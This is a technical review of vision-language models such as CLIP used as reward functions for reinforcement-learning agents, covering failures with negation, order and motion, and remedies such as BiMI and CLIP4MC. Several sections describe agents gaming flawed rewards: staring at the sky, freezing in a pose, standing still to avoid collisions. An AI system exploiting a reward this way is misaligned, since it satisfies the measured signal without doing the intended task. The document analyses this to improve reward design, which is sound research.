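In one test, the model chooses among four captions for a picture. Guessing gets 25%, most CLIP-type models scored about that, and the best scored 39%. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption only named objects in the picture, but 3% of the time when it only said that something was absent. It did much worse than guessing in the second case because it tended to choose captions that contained the right noun but said the object was absent, such as "this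 image does not include a dog" for a photograph of a dog.

Larger encoders, with up to 632 million parameters in the image network, did no better. When Alhamoud and colleagues mapped the embeddings of plain and negated captions, CLIP's overlapped. ConCLIP, a version fine-tuned to handle negation, separated them but put the negated captions for different objects in nearly the same place. A reward based on ConCLIP would therefore give an image nearly the same score for "no blocks" as for "no cups".

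A second test is closer to how a reward works because it ranks pictures against a fixed text. CLIP's top five results included the right picture in 54.8% of searches with ordinary captions, and in 48.0% when the captions had an extra sentence about an absent object. The drop is small, but the rest of the caption is often enough to identify the picture. A harder version used 10,000 pairs of generated pictures, one with a certain object and one without it. With negated captions, NegCLIP, the version of CLIP trained on swapped words, dropped 23.0 points on this version, and ConCLIP dropped 18.0. An agent clearing a table faces this harder problem because its frames differ mainly in whether the blocks are there.

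Fine-tuning on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negations raised CLIP's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%. On the search test, Alhamoud and colleagues report a rise from 48.0% to 57.8%, but most of that gain did not require the synthetic captions, since fine-tuning on the original captions of the same pictures raised the score to 54.5%.

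Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 queries against about a million video frames in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* and found that even punctuation changes altered the results. If "a table without blocks" works better than "no blocks on the table" on a few test frames, the reason may be unrelated to negation.

### Can a single vector mean "not"?

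Two formal results suggest that the trouble lies deeper than the training data, but both depend on strong assumptions.

Brody (2023) proves in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* that no encoder that compares embeddings by cosine can be logically perfect. A logically perfect encoder would give a true description a similarity of exactly 1 to the picture and a false one exactly −1. It would also give 1 to true descriptions joined by "and" or "or".

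A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog illustrate the proof. The embedding of "a cat" must point in exactly the same direction as that of the cat picture, and the same holds for "a dog" and the dog picture. "A cat or a dog" is true of both pictures, so its embedding must point in the same direction as both of theirs, which means all five embeddings point the same way. But "a cat" is false of the dog picture, so their embeddings must also point in opposite directions, which is a contradiction.

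This argument depends entirely on the exact scores. Brody leaves open what happens if a true description only has to score close to 1. A reward needs even less, because only the order of the frames matters. In the example with two coordinates, the vector (0.71, −0.71) could represent "no blocks on the table". A bare table would score 0.71 and a table with blocks would score 0.

The negation condition in *Is CLIP ideal?* is milder, since it only requires some similarities to be greater than others. It has three parts:

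- "Not a chair" is less similar to "a chair" than to any other text.
- A picture of a chair matches "not a chair" worse than it matches any other text.
- "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more alike than "a chair" and "a penguin", because many pictures fit both negations.

The proof assumes that the embeddings of M object words are spread evenly, so that every pair has a cosine of −1/(M − 1) and they all sum to zero. It then represents "not a chair" by the vector closest to the other objects and farthest from chairs, which points exactly opposite to "a chair". Reversing two vectors does not change the angle between them, so the negations of two objects are only as similar as the objects themselves, and the third part fails.

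As with the superposition lemma, the contradiction comes from using the best possible vector, which the condition does not require. For example, three objects could have vectors that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5, and pictures could have the same vectors as words. Each negation could point away from its object but tilt 45 degrees out of the plane, always to the same side. The cosine would then be −0.71 between "a chair" and "not a chair", 0.35 between "a penguin" and "not a chair", and 0.25 between any two negations, which satisfies all three parts of the condition.

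The paper's own fix, which compares every word with every image patch, raised accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 41.5% to 48.6%, a much smaller gain than on spatial relations.

### A region instead of a point

The caption "not a cat" fits pictures of dogs, apples and nearly everything else. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, November 2025) therefore argues that such a caption should correspond to a region of the embedding space. The paper offers a proof that no single vector can score all pictures without a cat above all pictures with one by a fixed margin.

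The proof has a gap. It assumes that cat pictures score at most β and all others at least β + δ, where δ is the margin, and shows that β + δ cannot be positive. This contradicts a positive margin only if β is at least zero, but β can be negative. For example, the vector opposite to "cat" might score cat pictures at −0.3 or below and all others at −0.1 or above.

Their method works without the proof. A language model splits "a table but no blocks" into two plain captions, "a table" and "blocks", with embeddings a and n. The region contains every vector whose cosine with a is at least t and whose cosine with n is less than t. Pictures are then scored by their similarity to a direction through the middle of this region,

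d = [ sin(φ + θ/2)·a − sin(φ − θ/2)·n ] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between a and n, and φ is the angle whose cosine is t. The best values of t were between 0.90 and 0.95.

With t = 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees between the captions, d is about 1.31a − 0.38n. A picture's score is then 1.31 times its similarity to "a table" minus 0.38 times its similarity to "blocks". The region is again a single vector, and in practice the method sets how much of the unwanted text to subtract. It fails when the two captions are too far apart. At t = 0.9, the coefficient on n becomes positive when the angle exceeds about 52 degrees, so the unwanted object raises the score.

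Without retraining the encoders, the method raised the share of negated COCO searches that returned the right picture in the top five from 47.9% to 55.1% for CLIP and from 57.2% to 68.9% for SigLIP 2. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues report an average improvement of about 30% over earlier methods across searches, multiple-choice questions and image generation.

The search results are weak evidence about rewards, because deleting the negated phrase would probably have worked about as well. On captions without negation, CLIP gets 54.8% and SigLIP 2 gets 68.7%. But for an agent clearing a table, deleting the phrase leaves "a table", a goal that doesn't reward the agent for removing the blocks.

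### Subtracting the unwanted state

Researchers on autonomous driving had already tried subtraction, for a different reason. A collision is easy to picture, but "drive safely" doesn't describe any particular picture. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewarded a simulated car with 1 minus the similarity between the current frame and "White car collides with a blue car." The researchers replaced the coloured rectangles in a simple highway simulator with realistic cars. In the densest traffic, the trained car went 30 steps without a collision in 11 of 17 test runs, compared with 5 when the reward was similarity to "White car drives safely."

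The collision prompt may be only partly responsible for the car's survival. A car that received the same fixed reward at every step, without an encoder, survived in 9 of the 17 runs. CLIP's similarities are generally low, so 1 minus the similarity gives the car a large reward for each step it survives, with only small variations.

*VLM-RL* (2024) tested the collision reward in CARLA, a more realistic city simulator where the car can stand still. The car averaged 0.08 km/h and covered about 5 metres per episode, and a car that barely moves rarely collides. Three rewards based on similarity to a desired state also left the car below 0.5 km/h, so subtraction isn't the only cause. Adding a speed reward to the collision reward raised the car's speed to 18.1 km/h, but it then collided in 92% of episodes.

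Their own reward takes half the similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" and subtracts half the similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The result sets a target speed, so a car on a clear road loses reward by standing still. The reward also depends on the car's lane position and heading. A car trained with this reward averaged 17.4 km/h and completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with 2.15 for the collision reward with speed added. It still collided in 68% of episodes.

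The vehicle data may explain much of this improvement. The wanted sentence is also an odd choice because it contains "no car accidents". If the encoder ignores "no", this sentence partly cancels the one it is meant to oppose. Wording such as "a clear road" would avoid the problem.

The table shows the same designs applied to the invented example of a table and blocks. In the last row, the robot's arm covers the camera, and the frame matches neither word.

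| Frame | "No blocks on the table", with "no" ignored | 1 minus similarity to "blocks" | Similarity to "table" minus similarity to "blocks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Table with blocks | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Arm covering the camera | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Penalising only the unwanted state gives a covered camera the same reward as a bare table, and covering the camera is probably easier to learn. Also rewarding the wanted state removes that shortcut, but the agent could still hide the blocks behind something else on the table, because the camera can only show that no blocks are visible.

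Subtraction also works only if the encoder can recognise the unwanted state. A designer could try to enforce "exactly three blocks in the box" by subtracting the similarity to "four blocks in the box", but an encoder that confuses three with four would subtract about the same amount whether the box held three blocks or four.

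## Instructions in Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter

Much of the evidence on relations, counts and negation comes from ranking pictures or captions, which doesn't show how much a wrong ranking harms an agent's performance. Huang and colleagues measured that harm in three games where an agent must follow a long series of written instructions. The similarity score was a bonus on top of the true reward for reaching the final goal.

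### Three games and two reward models

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game in which the player climbs through rooms, collects keys and tries not to fall. Huang and colleagues wrote 97 instructions for it, such as "climb down the middle ladder". Minigrid is a family of puzzles drawn with plain coloured shapes on a grid. In the version they used, the agent explores nine rooms and has to touch certain objects in the right order. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers food, water and materials and fights off zombies, and the instructions led step by step to mining a diamond.

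In the methods Huang and colleagues tested, the agent works on one instruction at a time and moves to the next when the similarity scores for the current one add up to 2.0. At a steady score of 0.25, this takes eight steps. The cap prevents the agent from lingering to collect reward indefinitely, but the agent can still collect the full 2.0 for the wrong behaviour and move on.

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of computing the score. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the current frame only. ELLM-, a simplified version of an earlier method, compares it with the changes over a stretch of recent frames. Both used CLIP fine-tuned on expert play, with 80,000 pairs of behaviour and instruction for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma. They also tried X-CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned videos, but it did no better. In Crafter and Minigrid, only about a fifth of the pairs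 that X-CLIP accepted were real matches.

The fine-tuned CLIP models seemed to do well on held-out pairs, recognising at least 94% of the real matches. Their precision was about 0.7 in Minigrid, 0.83 to 0.88 in Montezuma and 0.98 in Crafter. The Crafter figure is doubtful because the F1 score in the same table, which combines precision and recall, implies a precision of only 0.62 or 0.76, depending on the model. The pairs also came from expert play, whereas an agent in training spends most of its time in situations that an expert avoids.

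### Altering the pairs

Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of error. State entanglement means the score depends on shared words rather than the resulting state, as with the red and blue pills. Composition insensitivity means the agent gets a high score on an instruction with several parts, such as "tidy the room before leaving", even when a part is missing or the order is wrong. Giving the agent one instruction at a time doesn't prevent composition insensitivity, because the error occurs within a single instruction.

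To look for these errors, they took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered one side. The examples in the table are invented.

| Alteration | Behaviour | Instruction | Fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames reversed | Climbing down a ladder, played backwards | "Climb down the ladder" | No |
| Instruction negated | Climbing down a ladder | "Do not climb down the ladder" | No |
| Order swapped | Opening the door, then waving | "Wave, then open the door" | No |
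| Behaviour cut short | Taking the key | "Take the key, then open the door" | No |
| Instruction cut short | Taking the key, then opening the door | "Take the key" | Yes |

The altered pairs received high scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as wrong answers. Huang and colleagues count all these scores as errors, but the last row shouldn't count, because an agent that takes the key and then opens the door has still taken the key. The negation errors probably did little harm in training, since none of the Montezuma instructions they print contains "not".

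Behaviour that stops partway through an instruction matters most, because an agent can produce it easily. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward by moving in the direction an instruction mentioned, without making the well-timed jump it also required. Actions done in the wrong order matter too, and the next section explains why even a score computed from several frames can miss them.

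### Worse than no extra reward

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained agents with a reward for novelty that ignores the instructions. Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *DEIR*, developed this reward. At each step, it compares the new observation with every earlier one in the episode:

r = min over earlier steps i of [ (distance between observations)² / (distance between the histories that led to them) ].

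Taking the minimum means that a view gets little reward if it resembles anything the agent has already seen. Dividing by the distance between histories raises the reward when similar histories lead to very different views, which suggests that the agent's own action made the difference. Wan and colleagues tested the method mainly on Minigrid, so it is a strong baseline there.

The score for each game combines the success rates s₁, …, s_N on its N instructions:

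score = exp( (1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_k) ) − 1.

| Added to the true reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Similarity, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| Similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Novelty and similarity, current frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
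| Novelty and similarity, recent frames | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

The falls of 49% and 41% are averages over three very different games, and Minigrid contributes the most to both. They also compare rewards for following instructions with rewards for exploring, which help agents in different ways. The first row, for agents with no added reward, is a fairer comparison. Agents with a similarity reward did worse than these in every game, although the difference in Montezuma was tiny. The clearest harm was in Minigrid, where adding the single-frame similarity reward to the novelty reward lowered the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

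The Montezuma scores are so low that they are hard to interpret. If the success rates are percentages, an agent that completed three of the 97 instructions every time and none of the others would score 0.15. All six methods are therefore within about one instruction of each other. The agents trained for 8 million frames, while Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that mastering the game takes about a billion.

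A map of where the Montezuma agents received reward helps explain the poor results. The rewards were spread over much of the room, and agents received them even for falling off cliffs. The room fills the screen and the character is small, so a frame of a fall probably looks much like a frame of a jump. In Minigrid, the reward often came too early, but it also often didn't come when the agent had reached the goal.

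In Crafter, the encoder was only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found that the fixed instructions also held agents back, because they didn't cover events such as a zombie attack. Even with a perfectly accurate reward for following those instructions, an agent might still have scored below one that was free to ignore them.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Correct rewards for intermediate steps should help a great deal. An agent with no guidance searches more or less at random, and the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. Covering a distance of 10 takes about 100 steps, while covering ten separate distances of 1 takes about 10 steps in total. Huang and colleagues use this argument to explain why instructions are worth rewarding, then ask which kind of error reduces the benefit more.

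They replaced the encoder with a simulated reward model that used the exact game state, so they could add errors on purpose. In one version, the model omitted x% of the correct rewards. In another, it gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in x% of the irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones, although each was only a tenth the size of a correct reward.

However, the two versions don't contain equal amounts of error. Suppose a game has 10 states that should earn a reward of 1 and 1,000 that should earn nothing. With x at 10, the first judge withholds one reward. The second adds 100 false rewards, worth 10 in total, which is as much as all the correct ones. Real encoders probably do produce far more false rewards than missed ones, because most states are irrelevant. But then the result partly reflects how common each error is, so it is weaker evidence of the harm done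 by a single error.

A second experiment in Montezuma used a shorter task in which the agent had to leave through a particular door. Its novelty reward was RND, an older method. The learning score in the table is higher when the agent learns sooner.

| Added to the true reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None learned | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
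| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and instruction reward that also pays a little near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and instruction reward that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The judge that ignored the order of the instructions did the most harm. Its agents kept collecting the reward for the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door, without first getting the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agents rarely discovered this.

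Huang and colleagues treat the novelty-only agent as a case where every instruction reward is a false negative. On that reading, withholding all the rewards lowers the learning score from 0.608 to 0.550, while adding false ones lowers it to 0.183 or 0.051. False negatives seem to do little harm when something else guides the agent, but without the novelty reward, withholding every instruction reward lowers the success rate from 100% to 0%.

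The novelty-only agent also learned faster than the agent with perfect instruction rewards and no novelty reward. It found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the other agent followed the instructions down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. So even perfect instruction rewards can slow an agent down if the instructions describe a poor route.

Newer judges make both kinds of error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a pretrained model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never solved the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error, where a generative model scored a robot only 2 out of 5 for fully opening a drawer. The paper describes both kinds of error as harmful.

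### The theoretical argument

Huang and colleagues also argue from theory that false positives are worse. They treat the similarity reward as an estimate h(s) of the true reward still obtainable from state s, whose correct value is V*(s). An earlier framework, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, limits how far an agent trained on such estimates can fall short of the best policy. One part of the shortfall comes from incomplete training. The other, called the bias, is at most a constant times B₁ + B₂, where

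B₁ = the expected sum, along the best policy's path, of (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)),

B₂ = the expected sum, along the trained agent's path, of γᵗ⁻¹ (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)).

Here β is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much the agent relies on the estimates, and Ṽ* is the best value obtainable under the altered reward.

The most convincing part of the argument is that the two sums are taken over different paths. Underestimates add to B₁ only on the best policy's path, while overestimates add to B₂ on the agent's own path. Training steers the agent toward states with high estimates, so it leads the agent to false positives but doesn't change which false negatives add to B₁.

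The formal theorem claims more than this. It states that false negatives leave the limit on the bias in place, while false positives remove it. The proof relies on the condition that no estimate is higher than the estimates one step ahead can justify:

h(s) ≤ max over actions of [ reward + γ · (expected h of the next state) ].

If this condition holds everywhere, B₂ can't be positive, so B₁ alone limits the bias. Either a false positive or a false negative can break the condition. Suppose two successive states have correct values of 0.8 and 0.9, and the encoder scores the first correctly but gives the second 0. Neither estimate is too high, but the condition fails because the first state is scored 0.8 and the only state that can follow it is scored 0. The proof therefore doesn't cover an encoder that misses a single step in the middle, although it does cover one that misses everything.

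The claim that false positives remove the limit altogether is also too strong. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1 and no reward is negative, B₂ can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at the discount factor of 0.95 that Huang and colleagues used in Crafter and Minigrid. A looser limit also doesn't prove that agents learn more slowly, because the actual shortfall may be far below it.

Another problem is that one of the paper's appendices defines h as V* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Under that definition, the estimate could never be too high, so false positives could not occur. The theory is therefore best read as explaining how false positives can do more damage, while the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

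### BiMI: a threshold, a single payment and a discount

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI ("binary mutual information"), is designed to reduce false positives, even if that means more false negatives. It changes the reward in three ways.

The designer first sets a threshold by collecting pairs in which the behaviour fulfils the instruction, computing their similarities, and picking a value that about 90% of them exceed. (The published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile, which would reject nine real matches in ten, but the high recall in the tests suggests that they used the threshold described in the text.) Any score below the threshold earns no reward, which removes the small rewards that agents had been collecting everywhere. A fall that scores as high as a real jump is still rewarded, because the threshold is based only on correct behaviour.

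The second change is to reward each instruction only once, when the score passes the threshold. The next instruction then begins, so the agent can't accumulate reward by staying where the score is high. However, a mistaken reward also moves the agent to the next instruction, and it then has no further reason to carry out the one it skipped.

The third change reduces the reward for instructions whose scores pass the threshold suspiciously often. The designer looks at the previous round of training and computes s(l), the average share of steps on which instruction l passed. Dividing by the sum over all instructions gives p(l), and the reward becomes

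r = max( 1 − p(l), 0 ) if the score passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four instructions pass on 16%, 2%, 1% and 1% of steps. Their values of p are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so after the discount the reward is 0.20 for the first and at least 0.90 for the others. But p only measures how often an instruction passes relative to the others. If all four passed on 20% of steps, each would have a p of 0.25, the same as if all four passed on 1%. The discount therefore reduces the reward for one faulty instruction among many good ones, but does little about an encoder that passes all of them too easily.

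In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model that reads the current frame and the second for the model that reads recent frames.

| Added to the true reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| Threshold and single payment | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
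| Full BiMI and novelty | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

In Minigrid, BiMI did much better than the raw similarity reward. But combining it with novelty scored only about as well as novelty alone, so BiMI mainly kept the similarity reward from doing harm. In Montezuma, the combination scored more than 50% higher than novelty alone, or about five instructions instead of three on the earlier reading of the score. Agents also picked up the first room's key more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer rewards mark a few reliable points along the way, and the novelty reward helps the agent get from one to the next.

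In Crafter, full BiMI scored 15% and 12% below the raw similarity reward. Players must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, but the discount treats repeated successes as a sign of error. The threshold and one-time reward without the discount did slightly better than raw similarity, but every version scored well below an agent given no instructions.

Requiring more confidence also works for other judges. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned generative model to judge whether robot attempts had succeeded. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives in a hand-labelled set of 40.

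### Abstract graphics or spatial reasoning?

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried CLIP, without fine-tuning it, on three Minigrid tasks that all involve finding keys and opening doors. They used Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline regularisation. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks.

Agents could learn the tasks with a better reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had a language model write a reward machine, a list of stages with a short program that checks when each stage is complete. In the simplest task, the agent earned 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and lost 0.2 for dropping the key. Agents trained this way solved all three tasks. But the programs read the exact state of the game, so they didn't have to recognise anything in a picture.

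Creus Castanyer and colleagues suspect that CLIP failed because its spatial reasoning is weak and because the graphics were unlike anything in its training data. Earlier experiments show that either problem alone can cause failure. Mahmoudieh and colleagues' robot arm failed to arrange ordinary blocks, though the graphics were not especially abstract. Rocamonde and colleagues' car failed to climb a plainly drawn hill until they added realistic textures, even though that goal hardly depends on how objects are arranged.

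Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the graphics are not the whole problem in Minigrid, although the researchers blame its abstract shapes. Fine-tuning on many Minigrid pictures should have made those shapes familiar, yet about 30% of the matches the encoders accepted were still wrong, and the agents did worse than with no added reward. A cleaner test would redraw the same maps with realistic textures and change nothing else. If CLIP still failed, unfamiliar graphics could not be the only cause.

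The prompts may be a third cause. The baseline prompt described an agent that "has not picked up any key, and has not opened any door". An encoder that ignores "not" would represent this as picking up keys and opening doors, which is nearly the goal. The line between the two prompts would then have little to do with progress, and regularisation would push the reward toward that line. A baseline such as "The agent is in a locked room" might have worked better.

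### Rewarding approach in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a first-person game with blocky but recognisable animals and trees, contrastive rewards have done better. MineCLIP, an encoder trained on narrated gameplay videos, compares the last 16 frames with a prompt such as "hunt a cow". Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the animal is in view, near or far. An agent chasing an animal therefore gets little extra reward for getting closer.

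Their encoder, CLIP4MC, uses the size of the animal in the picture as a stand-in for how complete the task is. During training, they sometimes swap a correct video for a wrong one, and they do this more often when the target looks small:

probability of a swap = 0.5 × max( 0, 1 − (share of the picture the target fills) / 0.02 ).

A target that fills 1% of the picture is swapped a quarter of the time, and one that fills 2% or more is never swapped, so the encoder learns to give lower scores to distant targets. Many of the training videos didn't match their narration, so Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the set and trained an ordinary MineCLIP on it for comparison. The table gives the success rates of the trained agents.

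| Task | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned videos | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Fight a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |

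CLIP4MC did best on all four hunting tasks, where the animal runs away after the first blow and the agent has to catch up with it. It made little difference to milking and shearing, which involve no chase. Each result is an average of only four runs, and the MineCLIP results for hunting varied widely between them. With the original MineCLIP, agents sent to hunt a chicken tended to stare at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward.

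The target's size in the image indicates how close the agent is, but not whether it has finished the task. A cow standing unharmed in front of the agent fills as much of the image as one that is about to die. An agent rewarded only by this score might learn to follow the cow around, but Jiang and colleagues also gave a reward of 100 for a kill. They multiplied the similarity reward by 0.1, so a perfect score at every step of a 500-step episode would add up to no more than 50.

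The method also needs a target that is visible from the start. Jiang and colleagues expected no benefit for "dig a hole", because there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one. When they trained agents on that prompt, those trained with CLIP4MC did much better than random actions but got lower MineCLIP scores than those trained with the original MineCLIP.

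## Goals defined by order or motion

Suppose a kitchen robot has to cut raw chicken, wash the knife and then cut bread. If it washes the knife before cutting the chicken and then the bread, it has done the same three things but contaminated the bread. Its wrist camera takes one close-up per step, labelled C for cutting chicken, W for washing the knife and B for cutting bread. The frames are C, W, B in the correct order and W, C, B in the wrong one.

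Both histories end in frame B, so a reward computed from only the current frame gives them the same final value. The sum of the rewards, R(C) + R(W) + R(B), is also the same in either order. With discounting, the two returns differ by (1 − γ)(R(C) − R(W)). The sign of this difference depends on whether the chicken frame or the washing frame matches the prompt better, not on which order is right.

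Some methods score a whole video by averaging the embeddings of its frames. The average includes the washing step, which the last frame doesn't show, but it doesn't depend on the order of the frames, since (C + W + B)/3 equals (W + C + B)/3.

These arguments hold for every image encoder, however good, because they assume only that a frame's embedding doesn't depend on earlier frames. But they require the frames to be identical. If the knife in the wrong history is visibly dirty, the two last frames differ, and a better encoder might detect the difference.

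Failing to recognize a step is a separate problem from failing to check the order of steps. An encoder that gives nearly the same embedding to a knife under running water and a knife under a dry tap can't confirm that the knife was washed, whenever that step occurs. Better training can fix this, but checking order requires a score that uses several frames and their positions in the sequence.

### ViSTa: matching videos to descriptions

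Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, tested both abilities with more than 4,000 videos and step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 of the videos come from a simulated home, over 900 show real objects, and 53 come from Minecraft. The videos fall into eight levels, from a single action at level 1 to eight in a row at level 8. Even a single action can be complicated, since heating an apple means putting it in the microwave, turning the microwave on, waiting and taking the apple out.

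The videos come in small groups, each with a set of candidate descriptions. A model scores every description against every video, and its answer for a video is the description with the highest score.

| Model | Frames per video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | Similarity between the average frame embedding and the description |
| ViCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on captioned videos | 8 | Similarity between a single video embedding and the description |
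| GPT-4o, a generative model | 16 | The model describes the frames, then rates how well each description fits |

Before comparing scores, Wybitul and colleagues standardized them for each description by subtracting its average score over the videos in the group and dividing by the spread. This removes any general tendency for one description to score higher than the others, the flaw that makes WhatsUp hard to apply to rewards.

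All three models recognised objects well. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse on properties, such as whether a lamp was on, and poorly on actions, such as telling a heated banana from one left in a microwave that was never turned on. GPT-4o also had trouble with complicated actions like heating. The models did better on real videos than on corresponding scenes in the simulated home, which fits the finding that realistic textures helped with kneeling and hill climbing.

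To test whether models recognize the order of actions, Wybitul and colleagues used groups of two or three videos that show the same actions in different orders. CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did clearly better, but its score began to fall when videos had more than four actions and had dropped by about half at eight actions.

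CLIP's low score is expected, since averaging discards the order of the frames. ViCLIP receives the frames in sequence but also scores low, probably because contrastive training on videos, like training on pictures, seldom forces an encoder to register order. This may also be why Huang and colleagues found high scores for reversed and reordered behaviour in games, even with a model that took several frames as input.

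### Long videos that don't test order

CLIP did much better on another kind of group, and its accuracy held as the number of actions rose from two to eight. Each of these groups contains one original video and eight variations that share some of its first steps, or none. In an invented example, the original shows someone opening a drawer, taking out a banana and putting it in the fridge. One variation ends at the sink instead, and another begins with switching on a lamp. A model can match all three by recognizing the fridge, the sink and the lamp.

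CLIP's accuracy on these groups rose when it received more frames, presumably because it was less likely to miss the frame that showed the fridge. It also did better than ViCLIP when both received eight frames, which Wybitul and colleagues attribute to CLIP's larger size. High accuracy on long videos is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the order of events. A designer who tests a reward only against unrelated behaviour will overrate it, because an agent in training can try the right steps in the wrong order.

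Even the groups with reordered actions don't test order alone. In one example, the first video shows a person putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and picking the fork up. In the second, the person picks up the fork, puts it back in the sink and turns on the water. Only the first video shows someone holding the fork while the water runs. An ideal image encoder could tell the videos apart from shuffled frames, so CLIP's low score here probably reflects poor recognition as well as the loss of order.

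### Opening and closing

A video of a door opening, played backwards, shows a door closing. Both versions contain the same frames and have the same average frame, so neither a single frame nor the average can distinguish opening from closing. But most robot tasks only require the door to end up open, and one frame can show that.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on three such pairs of tasks in Meta-World. They compared the CLIP similarity reward with their own reward from a diffusion model, both computed from a single frame at a time. With either reward, the agents also received the simulator's success signal. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

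| Task | CLIP similarity | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0% | 40% |
| Close a door | 79.7% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 45.3% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Open a window | 9.7% | 74% |
| Close a window | 0% | 30% |

Much of the difference between opening and closing probably comes from the tasks themselves, rather than from CLIP scoring closed doors and drawers above open ones. The diffusion reward shows the same pattern, with closing easier for the door and the drawer and opening easier for the window. An arm can push a drawer shut by accident and receive the success signal, but it has to hook the handle to open it.

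The rewards in both columns use single frames, so the limit on what one frame can show doesn't explain why the diffusion model did better on five of the six tasks. A better single-frame reward can still improve results on goals defined by order or motion.

### Walking, running and flipping

Walking has no final pose that a frame could show. Suppose frames with the legs apart score 0.30 for "a person walking", and frames with the legs passing each other score 0.26. A walking agent averages about 0.28 per timestep, while one that freezes with its legs apart gets 0.30, so freezing is the best policy if the body can hold that pose.

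A video encoder could avoid this, because a clip of a frozen body differs from a clip of a moving one. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, using as the reward the similarity between ViCLIP's embeddings of the video and of a prompt such as "a dog walking". They compared this reward with a version of their diffusion reward that scores short clips. The table gives each agent's result on the simulator's own reward for walking.

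| Reward used in training | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP similarity | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| Video diffusion model | 145.6 | 60.2 |
| Simulator's own reward | 275.1 | 280.1 |

With ViCLIP, the dog struck a pose and held it, as one would expect with a single-frame reward. The humanoid took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided body. Most people who watched its video still accepted it as "a person walking", so the sideways movement was partly due to the prompt, which did not specify a direction.

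The video diffusion model did better on both bodies, which suggests that pretrained video models can supply a usable signal for walking. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Luo and colleagues tried clips of one, two, four and eight frames and reported the result for the best length on each task. Its results also vary between sets of runs, and the humanoid averaged 226 in a separate set of three.

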